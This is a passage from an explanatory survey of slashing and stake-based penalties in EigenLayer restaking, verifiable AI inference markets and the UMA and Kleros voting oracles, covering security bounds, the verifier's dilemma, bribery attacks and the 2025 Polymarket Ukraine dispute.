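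The number of combinations grows quickly, and nobody knows an efficient way to check every large network. EigenLayer's white paper gives a quicker test that can prove a network secure, although some secure networks fail it. For each service, the test divides the attack profit by the fraction of stake needed to corrupt the service, then splits the result among the service's operators in proportion to their stakes. The network is secure if no operator's total across all services exceeds its own stake.

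For example, three operators each stake 100 to support a service that any one of them could corrupt for a profit of 60. Dividing 60 by one third, the fraction of the total stake needed to corrupt the service, gives 180. Each operator's share of that is 60, which is less than its stake. If the same operators add a second, identical service, each share rises to 120 and the network fails the test. Any one of them could then attack both services and gain 20 after losing its stake.

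### How far one loss can spread

A network that only just passes can collapse after a small accident. For example, two operators with stakes of 1 and 99 might be able to attack a service only by acting together, for a profit of 100. They would lose 100 to gain 100, so the attack would not pay. If a software fault wipes out the smaller stake, which is 1 percent of the total, the other operator can attack alone, losing 99 to gain 100 and leaving the network with no stake.

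Durvasula and Roughgarden ask how much spare collateral prevents this. They require the stake of any group capable of an attack to exceed the profit by a fraction *γ*, so a buffer of 10 percent means at least 132 of stake against a combined profit of 120. If a share *ψ* of all stake suddenly disappears, the total loss, including the stake of operators who then attack, is less than

(1 + 1/*γ*) × *ψ*.

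For the proof, let *D* be the stake that disappears, *B* the stake of the operators who attack afterwards, and *P* their profit. They attack only if *P* is greater than *B*. Before the accident, the two groups together could have attacked the same services, so the buffer guaranteed that *B* + *D* was at least (1 + *γ*)*P*. So *B* + *D* is greater than (1 + *γ*)*B*, which means *B* is less than *D*/*γ*. The same reasoning covers a chain of attacks in which each slashing makes the next attack profitable.

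With a 10 percent buffer, an initial loss of 0.1 percent of the stake can grow to at most 1.1 percent. For an initial loss of 1 percent, the limits are:

| Buffer | Total loss stays below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 100% | 2% |

Durvasula and Roughgarden also prove that no better general limit exists.

The buffer must also absorb price changes. If every operator's stake lost 28.5 percent of its value, as EigenLayer's total did in the autumn of 2026, and attack profits stayed the same, a network would need a buffer of about 40 percent to remain secure. Durvasula and Roughgarden also assume that the attack profits are known, and describe estimating them in practice as an open problem.

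A single service cannot provide the buffer alone. Suppose three operators each have a stake of 100, and three services are each worth 100 to an attacker. Each pair of operators runs one service, and both must take part to corrupt it, so every service has 200 of stake against a profit of 100. If one operator disappears, however, the other two can corrupt all three services, gaining 300 and losing 200, even though one of those services never used the missing operator. In *How much should you pay for restaking security?*, Chitra and Pai (2024) object to the result because a service's safety depends on the collateral of any number of other services.

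Durvasula and Roughgarden offer a version of the guarantee that a group of services can check for itself. It protects only the stake of operators who work only for services in the group. The group must also have a large enough buffer to withstand an attack by all its shared operators, whether or not they would profit from joining. Even then, the guarantee covers only attacks in which every participant adds to the profit.

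### One service for each part of the stake

The version of EigenLayer that went live in 2025 prevents two services from counting the same slashable collateral. According to EigenCloud's *Unique Stake*, an operator divides its stake into portions, each slashable by only one service. In its example, an operator with 100 ETH allocates 85 ETH among several services and leaves the other 15 ETH unallocated.

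Under this rule, the operator in the earlier example would have to divide its 100 between the two services. With 50 behind each, the operator would gain 60 and lose 50 by attacking either one, so neither would be safe. Protecting both requires more than 120 in total. The rule adds no collateral, but each service can see how much it has. It also removes most of the advantage in Li's illustration, since no service can rely on the whole pool.

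Some double counting remains, because ETH that a validator allocates to a service still secures Ethereum, and an attacker who corrupted both could lose that ETH only once. The $4.52 billion total also overstates how much stake services can slash, because operators may leave stake unallocated or join a service without allocating any slashable stake to it.

### Splitting a stake across accounts

An operator can also reduce its penalty by dividing its stake among Sybil identities, which are accounts that appear to belong to different people. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) analyses two ways of doing this, in which the attacker either keeps some accounts out of the attack or uses several to carry it out.

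Under simple slashing, an attacking account loses its whole stake. Suppose an attacker has 200 ETH and needs only 100 ETH to corrupt a service. The attacker would lose all 200 ETH if it were in one account, but could split it equally between two accounts, attack with one and keep the other safe. A service should therefore measure its protection by the smallest stake that could corrupt it, and ignore anything else the attacker owns.

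Marginal slashing removes the reason to keep some accounts out of an attack. Each attacking account loses only the part of its stake that the attack needed, given what the other attacking accounts contributed. But the formula subtracts the attack's surplus stake from every account's penalty, so an attacker with more accounts gets the discount more times. Suppose an attack needs a stake of 100 and the attacker has 120, a surplus of 20. With one account, the attacker loses 120 − 20 = 100. With two attacking accounts of 60, it loses 40 from each, or 80 in total, which is less than the stake the attack required.

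A multiplicative rule takes the same fraction of every attacking account, so an attacker no longer benefits from splitting its stake across accounts. It can still benefit from withholding some stake when an attack covers several services. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker with 1.5 units of stake withholds 0.1 and reduces its penalty from 1.398 to 1.36. Its accomplices pay more, and the total penalty rises slightly.

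| Slashing rule | Does keeping accounts out of the attack help? | Does attacking with several accounts help? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes | No |
| Marginal | No | Yes |
| Multiplicative | Sometimes, when several services are attacked | No |

Chitra and colleagues prove that no slashing rule that meets three conditions can remove both opportunities in every network. The total penalty must not depend on how an attacker divides stake among accounts that behave identically. The penalty must leave the attackers with no more stake than the attack needed. The penalty on each account must be between zero and that account's stake.

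The impossibility result still allows rules that work well in particular networks. Splitting a stake lowers the chance of a successful attack when all services are alike and operators join them at random, but it can raise that chance when some services need much more stake to corrupt than others. A service can limit the number of attacking accounts by approving its operators, but the impossibility result holds even then.

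### Slashing without proof

Ethereum slashes a validator only when someone produces contradictory signatures. EigenLayer lets a service slash its operators for any reason, without proof that a program can check. A service can therefore penalise slow or careless work, but this freedom also makes it easier to slash an operator wrongly.

Slashing originally destroyed the stake, but EigenCloud's *Redistribution is Live on Mainnet* announced that a service could instead send most kinds of slashed token to a recipient of its choice, including itself. This could compensate victims of an attack, but it could also reward a service for slashing honest operators. EigenCloud warns delegators that an operator and a service may collude to take their funds.

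On 29 March 2026 an operator named EigenYields used its own service to slash the stake others had delegated to it, and sent the tokens to its own investment vaults. A delegator describes the event in *EigenYields Yield AVS slashed ~250M on March 29, 2026* (2026). The operator's website listed about "250M" of slashed assets. Chainza interprets this figure as dollars in *Delegator Shield*, a grant application for an alert service. The delegator discovered the loss 35 days later, when they tried to withdraw about 1.52 stETH (a token representing staked ETH), worth about $3,570, and received almost nothing.

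EigenYields replied that it had announced a "planned allocation" on 13 April, two weeks after the slashing, and that delegators could withdraw from the vaults on 12 May. The thread does not show whether they succeeded. The operator used the penalty mechanism to move delegators' money and did not present the slashing as a punishment for misconduct.

*[DRAFT] ELIP-016*, a proposal to change EigenLayer's rules, identified services and operators as the main threats to the system. Some operators had stopped working but still held delegated stake, and a service could slash and redistribute tokens instantly. The proposal added a seven-day delay to the transfer of these tokens, during which a group of authorised key holders can stop it. EigenLayer's Protocol Council approved the proposal in June 2026 (mcurtis, 2026, *Protocol Council Evaluation*), and the delay is now part of the rules. One commenter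 objected that nothing notifies delegators when the seven days begin.

### Splitting the EIGEN token

Some faults are obvious to people who witness them but impossible to prove to a program. For example, an operator paid to store data might refuse to supply it today and release it tomorrow. People who requested the data know about the refusal, but the operator has signed nothing that proves it. EigenLayer calls this an "intersubjective" fault. According to Blockworks' *Eigen Labs drops white paper debuting EIGEN token*, staked ETH is meant to cover faults that can be proved objectively, and staked EIGEN is meant to cover intersubjective ones.

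Systems such as UMA and Kleros settle comparable disputes by a token vote, which a dishonest majority can win. EigenLayer instead lets a challenger split, or "fork", the EIGEN token by creating a second version in which the accused stakers no longer have their tokens. Holders, exchanges and services then choose which version to accept. If they abandon the original, the dishonest majority keeps tokens that few people want. This resembles social slashing on Ethereum, except that only EIGEN splits and Ethereum is unchanged.

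The penalty depends on people noticing the fault while it is happening, agreeing on who caused it, and accepting the same new token. Like social slashing, forking is slow, and newcomers must rely on other people's accounts of what happened, so it suits rare, serious failures better than routine disputes over poor service.

The strength of the threat also depends on the value of the staked EIGEN. Basis Desk reported that the token's price fell 48 percent in the four weeks to 18 November 2026, which would nearly halve what a given number of staked tokens could deter. No one appears to have forked EIGEN to punish a fault so far, but EigenCloud excludes the token from ordinary redistribution to keep it available for this purpose.

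### AI agents on EigenCloud

EigenCloud also sells a hosting service for AI agents called AgentKit. Its documentation lists two fees, one for computing and one for inference (running the AI model), both payable in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. Paying these fees does not create a stake that an agent's owner would lose if the agent deceived someone.

A service could use restaked collateral to secure AI work by requiring operators to allocate stake and slashing them for false results. EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* outlines a similar arrangement for cryptographic proofs of computation, in which one group of operators generates the proofs and another checks them at lower cost. To slash operators fairly, an AI service would need an equally reliable way to check a model's output.

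## Markets for computation and AI inference: penalties that depend on someone checking

Two conflicting signatures are enough to prove that a validator broke the rules, but nobody can tell a wrong result from a right one until someone repeats the calculation. In a market for computation, a stake therefore deters cheating only if someone checks the results and has a reason to keep checking.

Truebit was the first full design for such a market. Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed it in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017) because every computer maintaining Ethereum repeated every calculation, which left the network with about as much processing power as one smartphone. A buyer posts a task, and a participant called a solver does the work and posts an answer, backed by a deposit. For a limited time, anyone else who has put down a deposit can challenge the answer. If nobody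 does, the solver collects its fee.

### Finding the first wrong step

Ethereum can settle a challenge without repeating the whole calculation. The solver and the challenger start from the same input and end with different answers, so their work must diverge at some first step. The solver publishes short fingerprints of its work at evenly spaced points, and the challenger names the first one that differs from its own. They repeat this on the stretch between that point and the previous one until a single step remains, which Ethereum recomputes. If each round halves the stretch, a dispute over a billion-step calculation takes about 30 rounds. Whoever is wrong about the remaining step, or fails to reply in time, loses the dispute. The method works only if nobody can keep a challenge out of the ledger until the time limit passes.

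Optimistic rollups, such as Arbitrum and Optimism, use the same idea for payments and other transactions. They process transactions outside Ethereum's main ledger and post results that count as valid unless someone challenges them. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to machine learning. The step-by-step program that Ethereum can check is slow and has at most 4 GB of memory, while a model with 7 billion parameters took up about 26 GB. The parties therefore first use ordinary fast hardware to find the disputed operation in the neural network, then search only the instructions inside that operation.

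*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a design from the company Gensyn, also covers model training. It narrows a dispute to one training step and then to one operation within that step. The referee recomputes that operation with about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The disputing parties have to rerun parts of the training to find the step, but they repeat less than 6 percent of it with 20 saved checkpoints at each level of the search.

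In all these designs, one honest checker is enough to expose a false answer. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checkers has a 50 percent chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one is honest. But the honest checker still has to run the check, which costs money.

### Why checking stops

In the verifier's dilemma, a checker pays for every check but earns a reward only when it catches someone cheating. If nobody cheats, checking loses money, so a profit-seeking checker stops, and cheating becomes safe.

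Economists model penalties that depend on someone checking as an inspection game. Suppose a solver gains *g* from a false answer if nobody checks it and loses *S* if someone does. A checker pays *c* for each check and earns a bounty *B* for catching a cheat. Let *v* be the probability of a check and *q* the probability that the solver cheats.

On average, cheating earns the solver (1 − *v*)*g* − *vS*. If this were positive, the solver would always cheat, and the checker would respond by always checking. If it were negative, the solver would never cheat, and checking would stop. The two sides are in equilibrium only when it is zero, which gives

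*v* = *g* / (*g* + *S*).

A check earns the checker *qB* − *c* on average. This must also be zero in equilibrium, so

*q* = *c* / *B*,

provided that the bounty is larger than the cost of a check. The solver's stake does not appear in this second formula. Raising it makes cheating riskier, but the checker responds by checking less, until cheating breaks even again. The table shows this for a gain of 100 and a checking cost of 1:

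| What happens to the stake | Stake | Bounty | Answers checked | Answers false | False answers nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All burned, bounty paid separately | 900 | 50 | 10% | 2% | 1.8% |
| All burned, bounty paid separately | 9,900 | 50 | 1% | 2% | 1.98% |
| Half paid to the checker | 900 | 450 | 10% | 0.22% | 0.2% |
| Half paid to the checker | 9,900 | 4,950 | 1% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

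When the slashed stake is burned, making it eleven times as large doesn't change the rate of cheating and lets slightly more false answers through. Paying half of the stake to the checker reduces cheating, because the checker's bounty then grows with the stake.

Conway and colleagues derive a similar result, in which the rate of cheating depends on the cost of a check, the reward, and any loss the checker would suffer from a false answer. That loss gives a buyer who relies on the answer an extra reason to check it. They also note that a solver who cheats slightly less often than the equilibrium rate makes checking unprofitable, and so never gets caught.

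### Cheats who report themselves

If the bounty for reporting a cheat comes out of the cheat's stake, the cheat can reduce its penalty by reporting itself from a second account. If half of a stake of 900 goes to the reporter, the cheat loses only 450. If the reporter received the whole stake, the cheat could lose nothing. In either case, the independent checker earns nothing for its work and has less reason to check again.

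Truebit pays challengers at most half of a cheating solver's deposit, so a solver that reports its own cheating still loses at least the other half. Challengers also submit their challenges in a coded form and reveal them only after the deadline, so a cheat cannot wait for a challenge to appear and then copy it.

### Making checks pay when nobody cheats

Truebit addresses the dilemma by planting errors. In about one task in 1,000, the solver must submit a wrong answer on purpose, and whoever reports it wins a jackpot. The solver commits to both a right and a wrong answer before learning which one to submit. The choice depends on a random number derived partly from the solver's secret and partly from Ethereum's next block, so checkers cannot tell which errors are planted. If a check costs 1, a jackpot of at least 1,000 makes checking worthwhile even if no solver ever cheats.

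Buyers fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500 to 5,000 percent of the cost of the computation. A buyer would therefore pay 6 to 51 times that cost in total.

An attacker can also use the jackpot to drive checkers away. When several accounts report the same planted error, Truebit halves each account's payment for every additional account, so a checker gains nothing by reporting from two accounts. But an attacker who finds a planted error can report it from a hundred accounts and reduce everyone's payment to almost nothing. Once the other checkers have left, the attacker can submit a false answer that nobody examines.

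Teutsch and Reitwießner respond that checkers should choose tasks at random and join or leave depending on how many others are active. If the tax supports six checkers per task and the attacker controls at most a sixth of them, the chance that at least one independent checker examines any given task is above 99 percent.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces planted errors with several solvers who must each prove that they did the work. Each solver publishes a fingerprint of its intermediate results, mixed with a secret, and reveals one randomly chosen part of those results, so copying another solver's answer is not enough to prove that it did the work.

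opML instead tests whether checkers are paying attention. The solver first publishes its answer in coded form. Each checker combines the correct answer with its own account address, and the result determines whether it must respond. A checker who has not worked out the answer does not know whether its turn has come, and loses a deposit if it misses it. Half of the deposit goes to the solver, and the network burns the rest. Checking is the better choice whenever

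(chance of having to respond) × (deposit) > (cost of a check).

For a request that costs $0.001 to compute, Conway and colleagues suggest a 0.1 percent chance and a deposit of $1, which is exactly at the threshold. They estimate the extra cost at $0.002 per request, twice the cost of the computation but far less than Truebit's tax. However, the test shows only that a checker knows the answer, so one checker could compute it and share it with the others.

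### Auditing the auditors

A network can also order random audits and pay for them whether or not they find anything, but it then needs a way to check that the auditors did their job. Shelby, a storage network proposed by Aptos Labs and Jump Crypto, has its storage providers audit each other. *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY* (Crystal, Goren and Kominers, 2025) first analyses the case where nobody verifies these audits. Auditors earn a small reward for every provider they pass. In the only equilibrium without random choices, no provider stores any data, no one performs an audit, and every auditor reports that everyone else passed.

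Shelby prevents this by inspecting a random sample of the passes. For each pass in the sample, the auditor must produce the proof of storage that it should have received, which the blockchain can verify with certainty. An auditor who cannot produce a valid proof loses part of its stake. Let *r* be the reward for a pass, *c* the cost of an audit, *p* the chance of an inspection, and *ε* the chance that a provider's proof is faulty by accident. Honest auditing then requires a penalty of at least

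(1 − *p*)*r* / *p* + *c* / (*εp*).

The first term removes an auditor's profit from passing a provider who sent no valid proof. The second deals with the verifier's dilemma, which recurs among auditors because they can pass every proof without reading it. Such an auditor fails an inspection only if the proof was faulty, so the penalty must be larger when faults are rarer.

Crystal and colleagues estimate that an audit costs about $0.0000001 and earns five times that, and that Shelby inspects one pass in 5,000. By their formula, the smallest sufficient penalty is about $0.05 if one proof in a hundred is faulty and about $500 if one in a million is. They assume a penalty of at least $1,000, which is enough in both cases.

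Providers who collude gain little under these rules as long as they make up fewer than half of all providers. They still have to store their data, because outsiders audit them, but they can save money by not auditing each other. For 100 colluders, this saves at most $0.001 per round of audits at the estimated cost. The proof does not cover larger coalitions or an owner who runs many accounts. Goren works on Shelby at Aptos Labs, and the analysis uses a mathematical model rather than observations of real providers.

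Shelby's inspections work because the blockchain can verify a proof of storage cheaply and with certainty. Cryptographic proofs of computation have the same advantage. *Adversarial Procurement in Blockchains* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2026) studies markets for such proofs, where the main danger is that nobody delivers. It recommends choosing one main worker at random with others as backups, and finds that in some conditions slashing greatly reduces the cost of protection against failure. For AI models, however, producing a proof costs at least 10,000 times as much as running the program, according to Arun and colleagues. Most designs for AI markets therefore rely on repeating the work to check it.

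### When two honest machines disagree

Repeating an AI inference can give a different result even when both providers are honest. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models divide long sums among many parallel threads, and different GPUs divide them differently. Even a tiny discrepancy can change the next word a model picks, and the two texts then diverge. A rule that slashes for any mismatch would therefore punish honest providers.

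**Exact matching** avoids this by making every machine calculate the same way. EigenAI, an inference service built on EigenLayer, fixes the type of GPU, the software and the random numbers for each request. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a committee that reruns challenged requests on secure hardware and compares the outputs byte by byte. If fewer than two thirds of the committee confirm the operator's output, the operator loses stake, part of which goes to the challenger and the committee.

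In 10,000 test runs on two machines with the same type of GPU, every output matched, and the modified software kept 95 to 98 percent of the normal speed for the main calculations. No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100, which are different generations of GPU, so an honest operator with the wrong chip would fail every check. Even with the right chip, faulty memory caused mismatches until the testers made sure error correction was on. With exact matching, only people with the same hardware can check an operator.

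Verde allows different GPUs by fixing the order of the calculations, which makes them slower. Arun and colleagues measured these increases in running time for inference with Llama, a family of language models:

| Model size | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% |
| 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% |
| 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% |

At least two providers must also do the same work, and if all of them are dishonest, Verde accepts a false answer.

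**A tolerance** lets providers use their normal software by accepting small differences in results, but a provider can cheat undetected if its changes stay within the permitted error. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how much the results of each operation in a neural network varied across four types of GPU. Typical differences were between one part in a million and one part in 100,000. They set the permitted error at three times the largest difference observed, then tried to change a model's answer without exceeding it.

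All of these attacks failed. Against looser limits derived from the worst possible rounding error, attacks changed the answer in up to 12.6 percent of attempts on Qwen3-8B, a language model, and up to 58.6 percent on BERT-large, an older text classifier. A less conservative statistical version of those limits reduced the rates to 2.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and zero for BERT-large. The monitoring added 0.3 percent to Qwen3-8B's response time.

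Yao and colleagues also found no false accusations in 1,000 honest runs, but a test of that size cannot rule out a true rate of about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a network that checked a million honest answers a day would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. Another drawback of the strict limits is that no program on the blockchain enforces them. A committee has to rerun the disputed operation and vote, and the result is reliable only if most of its members are honest.

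Tolerances can also fail to catch lazy checkers. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design in which several checkers rerun each request, assumes that a checker who skips the work can only guess at random and will almost never get close to the right result. But a checker who runs a slightly compressed copy of the model may get much closer than a random guess would.

### Providers who cheat again and again

An inference provider may answer hundreds of thousands of requests under one stake, so a calculation based on a single request misses the opportunity to profit by cheating repeatedly. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) study providers who secretly run a cheaper model. Suppose a provider has a stake of 1,000, faces an audit 1 percent of the time, and loses 20 percent of its remaining stake whenever an audit catches it. The expected penalty for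 cheating on one request is 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 2, so a provider that saves 2 by cheating only breaks even. After three failed audits, the stake has fallen to 512 and the expected penalty to about 1, but the provider still saves 2 each time, which makes cheating profitable over the long run.

To prevent this, the initial stake must be larger than the single-request calculation suggests by a factor of

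1 + *δcα* / (1 − *δ*),

where *c* is the chance of an audit, *α* is the fraction slashed and *δ* is roughly the chance that the provider stays for another day. In the example, a *δ* of 0.95 requires 3.8 percent more stake. Shang and colleagues use values between 0.92 and 0.98, but they also report that 0.5 to 1.5 percent of operators leave each day, which implies about 0.985 to 0.995. At those values the extra stake rises to between 13 and 39 percent.

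At a *δ* of 0.95, persistent cheating would raise a provider's earnings by an estimated 5.4 to 8.2 percent on EigenAI and 2.6 to 3.9 percent on VeriLLM. The estimates come from prices and published rules, and do not show that any provider has cheated. Expelling providers whose stake falls below a minimum hardly helps, because cheating providers have collected most of the gains by then. Taking the whole stake at the first failure removes the gain from cheating, but an honest provider would then lose its whole stake over one faulty audit.

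Qazi's model of staked providers suggests a milder solution, in which a provider who has lost stake cannot work again until it has restored the full amount. Every new attempt then faces the original penalty, which closes the gap that Shang and colleagues found.

Qazi also finds that the threat of probation is credible only if returning under a new identity costs a provider at least as much as it would gain by escaping probation. That cost includes the entry fee, the stake at risk, and the earnings lost while the old deposit remains locked. A longer lock-up helps only up to a point, because providers give little weight to distant earnings. He finds that one level of probation works as well as several.

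Inference is the hardest case in Qazi's model, because a cheaper AI model can be hard to tell from the promised one. Measurements by Shang and colleagues on nine pairs of Qwen2.5 models make this less worrying, because substitutes closer in cost to the promised model gave a weaker audit signal but would also save a cheat less. On a scale from 0 to 1, their fitted curve gives a signal of about 0.6 for a substitute that costs half as much as the promised model and about 1 for one that costs a seventh as much.

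Even a perfect check of this kind shows only that the provider ran the promised model on the given input. If the model's answer is false or misleading, an honest rerun gives the same answer and the provider keeps its stake. To catch this, someone has to judge the answer itself, as in TRUST, where human and AI auditors stake on their verdicts.

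## UMA and Kleros: losing stake for voting against the majority

Some questions cannot be settled by rerunning a computation, such as whether Ukraine agreed to a mineral deal or whether a politician's jacket counts as a suit. UMA and Kleros, two services that began on Ethereum, put such questions to a vote and take stake from those who voted against the result.

UMA is an oracle whose best-known customer is Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a question is disputed, UMA's ruling decides which shares pay.

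### How UMA settles a question

UMA accepts an answer unless someone disputes it. On Polymarket, a proposer submits an answer with a bond, usually $750, and a disputer must post an equal bond. The dispute window lasts between two hours and two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Whoever turns out to be wrong forfeits their bond.

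Most answers go unchallenged. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 Polymarket proposals, or about 1 percent. Many disputes are routine. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half concerned answers submitted too early.

The bond alone deters only modest frauds. If a false answer has a 90 percent chance of being successfully disputed, a $750 bond deters frauds that would gain up to $6,750 (0.9 × 750 / 0.1). At 99 percent, the limit is about $74,000. Large markets therefore depend on traders who hold the opposite shares to dispute false answers, because those traders lose money if nobody does.

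On Polymarket, the first dispute cancels the proposal and reopens the question. A dispute over the next proposal can send the question to the holders of UMA's token, who must stake their tokens to vote. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the documentation of the voting system, a voter loses 0.1 percent of their stake for each missed or wrong vote, where "wrong" means different from the winning answer. The voters who chose the winning answer share the lost tokens in proportion to their stakes.

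Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens. Holders of 14 million vote for the winning answer, holders of 4 million vote for another, and the rest do not vote. UMA takes a total of 6,000 tokens from the last two groups. A voter with 10,000 tokens loses 10 for a wrong or missed vote and gains about 4 for a correct one.

UMA set the slashing rate at 0.1 percent when it launched this system in 2023, and can change it. It chose that rate so that someone who missed every vote would lose about as much as they earned in staking rewards. A proposal on the governance site Goverland would cut those rewards from about 20 percent a year to 16.8 percent. At either level, a wrong vote costs about two days' rewards.

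An answer wins only if voters use at least 5 million tokens in total and cast 65 percent of all staked tokens for that answer. Otherwise the question moves to the next voting round, and after four such delays UMA can delete it.

### How Kleros draws its jurors

Kleros is an arbitration service that gives each dispute to a small jury. *Accord* (2026), a design for a similar system on the Solana blockchain, describes how Kleros works. People stake Kleros's token, PNK, in a court that handles a particular kind of dispute. Kleros draws jurors at random, with chances proportional to their stakes, and the answer with the most votes wins. Jurors who voted for it receive the arbitration fees and the stakes that the other jurors forfeit.

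A party that dislikes the ruling can appeal to a new jury with twice as many members plus one. Kleros compares jurors' votes with the final ruling, so a juror in the first round can lose stake if a later jury disagrees.

### Why voters might tell the truth

Neither system has an independent record of the right answer, so both rely on a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. This is an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If voters cannot coordinate in any other way, the truth is an obvious candidate.

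Let *P* be the reward for voting with the majority, *L* the loss for voting against it, and *t* a voter's estimate of the chance that the true answer wins. A truthful vote is worth *tP* − (1 − *t*)*L* on average, and a false vote is worth (1 − *t*)*P* − *tL*. The advantage of telling the truth is the difference:

(2*t* − 1)(*P* + *L*).

Suppose a voter gains 1 for voting with the majority and loses 4 for voting against it. If the voter thinks the truthful answer has a 90 percent chance of winning, a truthful vote is worth 4 more on average than a false one. If the voter thinks that chance is only 40 percent, a false vote is worth 1 more. A larger penalty increases whichever advantage exists, so it cannot make a truthful vote more profitable for someone who expects a false answer to win.

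The penalty also has to be large enough to make checking worthwhile. Liu and colleagues estimate that checking an answer costs about $1 for five minutes of human work and $4 for twenty. Under UMA's rule, a voter with $1,000 staked loses $1 for a wrong vote, so a twenty-minute check costs more than the penalty it might prevent. Copying someone who seems well informed, or who has enough tokens to decide the result, costs less.

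### A bribe that costs nothing

In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) described an attack on this kind of voting that he credited to Andrew Miller. A briber promises to pay anyone who votes for a false answer, but only if that answer loses. In the basic version, voters in the minority earn nothing, so the briber offers slightly more than the majority's reward, *P*. If minority voters also lose a stake *L*, the briber has to cover that loss too and promises *P* + *L* + *ε*, where *ε* is a small extra amount.

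| | True answer wins | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Votes truthfully | *P* | −*L* |
| Votes falsely | −*L* + (*P* + *L* + *ε*) = *P* + *ε* | *P* |

Voting falsely pays more whichever answer wins. With a reward of 1, a loss of 4 and an *ε* of 0.1, the briber promises each false voter 5.1 if the truth wins. A false voter then ends up with 1.1 instead of 1 if the truth wins, and with 1 instead of −4 if the false answer wins. Every voter who cares only about money accepts, the false answer wins, and the briber owes nothing.

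Voters must believe the briber's promise, so the briber may have to lock the money in a smart contract. With 1,000 equal voters, at most 499 can vote falsely and still lose, so the briber would lock up 499 payments of 5.1, or about 2,545. If the penalty rises from 4 to 40, that amount rises to about 20,509, but the briber still gets all of it back if the attack succeeds.

At UMA's rates, the promised payment would be small. A voter in the minority loses 0.1 percent of their stake. A voter in the majority gains at most 0.054 percent (0.1 × 35/65), because voters with at least 65 percent of the stake share penalties from those with no more than 35 percent. The promised payment would therefore need to be slightly more than 0.154 percent of the stake to exceed the loss and the missed reward combined. For a voter with 10,000 tokens staked, that is just over 15.4 tokens.

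The same penalty is a stronger deterrent on Ethereum, where two contradictory signatures prove an offence even if the attack succeeds. A bribed validator can therefore lose its stake whether the attack succeeds or fails, provided that honest validators can still enforce the penalty. In a vote, bribed voters escape the penalty if the attack succeeds, because they are then in the majority. Buterin (2015) argued more generally, in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, that in many systems that rely on consensus, an attack costs the attackers nothing once there are enough of them to succeed.

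A defender could make the opposite promise, to pay truthful voters if they lose. One of the two sides then has to pay no matter which answer wins, so the attack is no longer free. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a reply to Buterin's argument, argues that even the simplest form of this voting may be somewhat resistant to the attack. It also mentions UMA's main economic defence, which is to pay voters in a token that should lose value if people stop trusting the oracle.

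A weakness of that defence is that a small holder who refuses the bribe still suffers the fall in price. Kannan and Deb identified the same problem on blockchains without slashing.

### The Ukrainian mineral deal

In March 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Traders had bought and sold about $7 million of shares. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the price of "Yes" rose from 9 percent to 100 percent between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had announced no agreement. Someone proposed "Yes", someone else disputed it, and UMA's voters ruled for "Yes".

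After the ruling, each share paid $1, so someone who had bought 10,000 shares early at 9 cents each would have turned $900 into $10,000. The $7 million is trading volume, which counts a share every time it changes hands, so the ruling probably moved less money than that.

Suspicion fell on a large UMA holder. ForkLog repeated a claim by the journalist Colin Wu that one person had cast 5 million tokens, 25 percent of the votes, through three accounts. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* named the account BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens and voted "Yes". It may have been one of the three.

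One holder with a quarter of the votes could not have met the 65 percent threshold alone, so holders of at least another 40 percent must also have voted "Yes", because they believed it, had bet on it, or expected it to win. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that people may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders visibly support a wrong answer, and cites a Polymarket case as an example.

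UMA's rule could not penalise the large holder, who had voted with the majority. The rule takes 0.1 percent of the stake of anyone who votes against the majority or doesn't vote, and gives those who voted with the majority a share of the tokens taken. If "Yes" had lost, a holder with 5 million tokens staked would have lost only 5,000.

Reports disagree about the motive. Wu wrote that the holder had profited, while *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* found no sign that any participant had gained much. UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack. Polymarket called the event "unprecedented", according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025). Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution* recorded that Polymarket acknowledged the result had gone against its users'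 expectations but refused refunds. According to PolymarketGuide, an independent guide, neither Polymarket nor UMA has ever refunded users over a disputed proposal.

In August 2025 UMA introduced a new version of its oracle that lets Polymarket restrict who may propose answers. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* explains that inexperienced proposers had often answered too early, lost their bonds and delayed markets by up to four days. Anyone may still dispute an answer. An approved proposer might not have submitted "Yes" in the Ukraine market before a deal existed, but the new version did not change the vote or its penalties.

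### Later disputes

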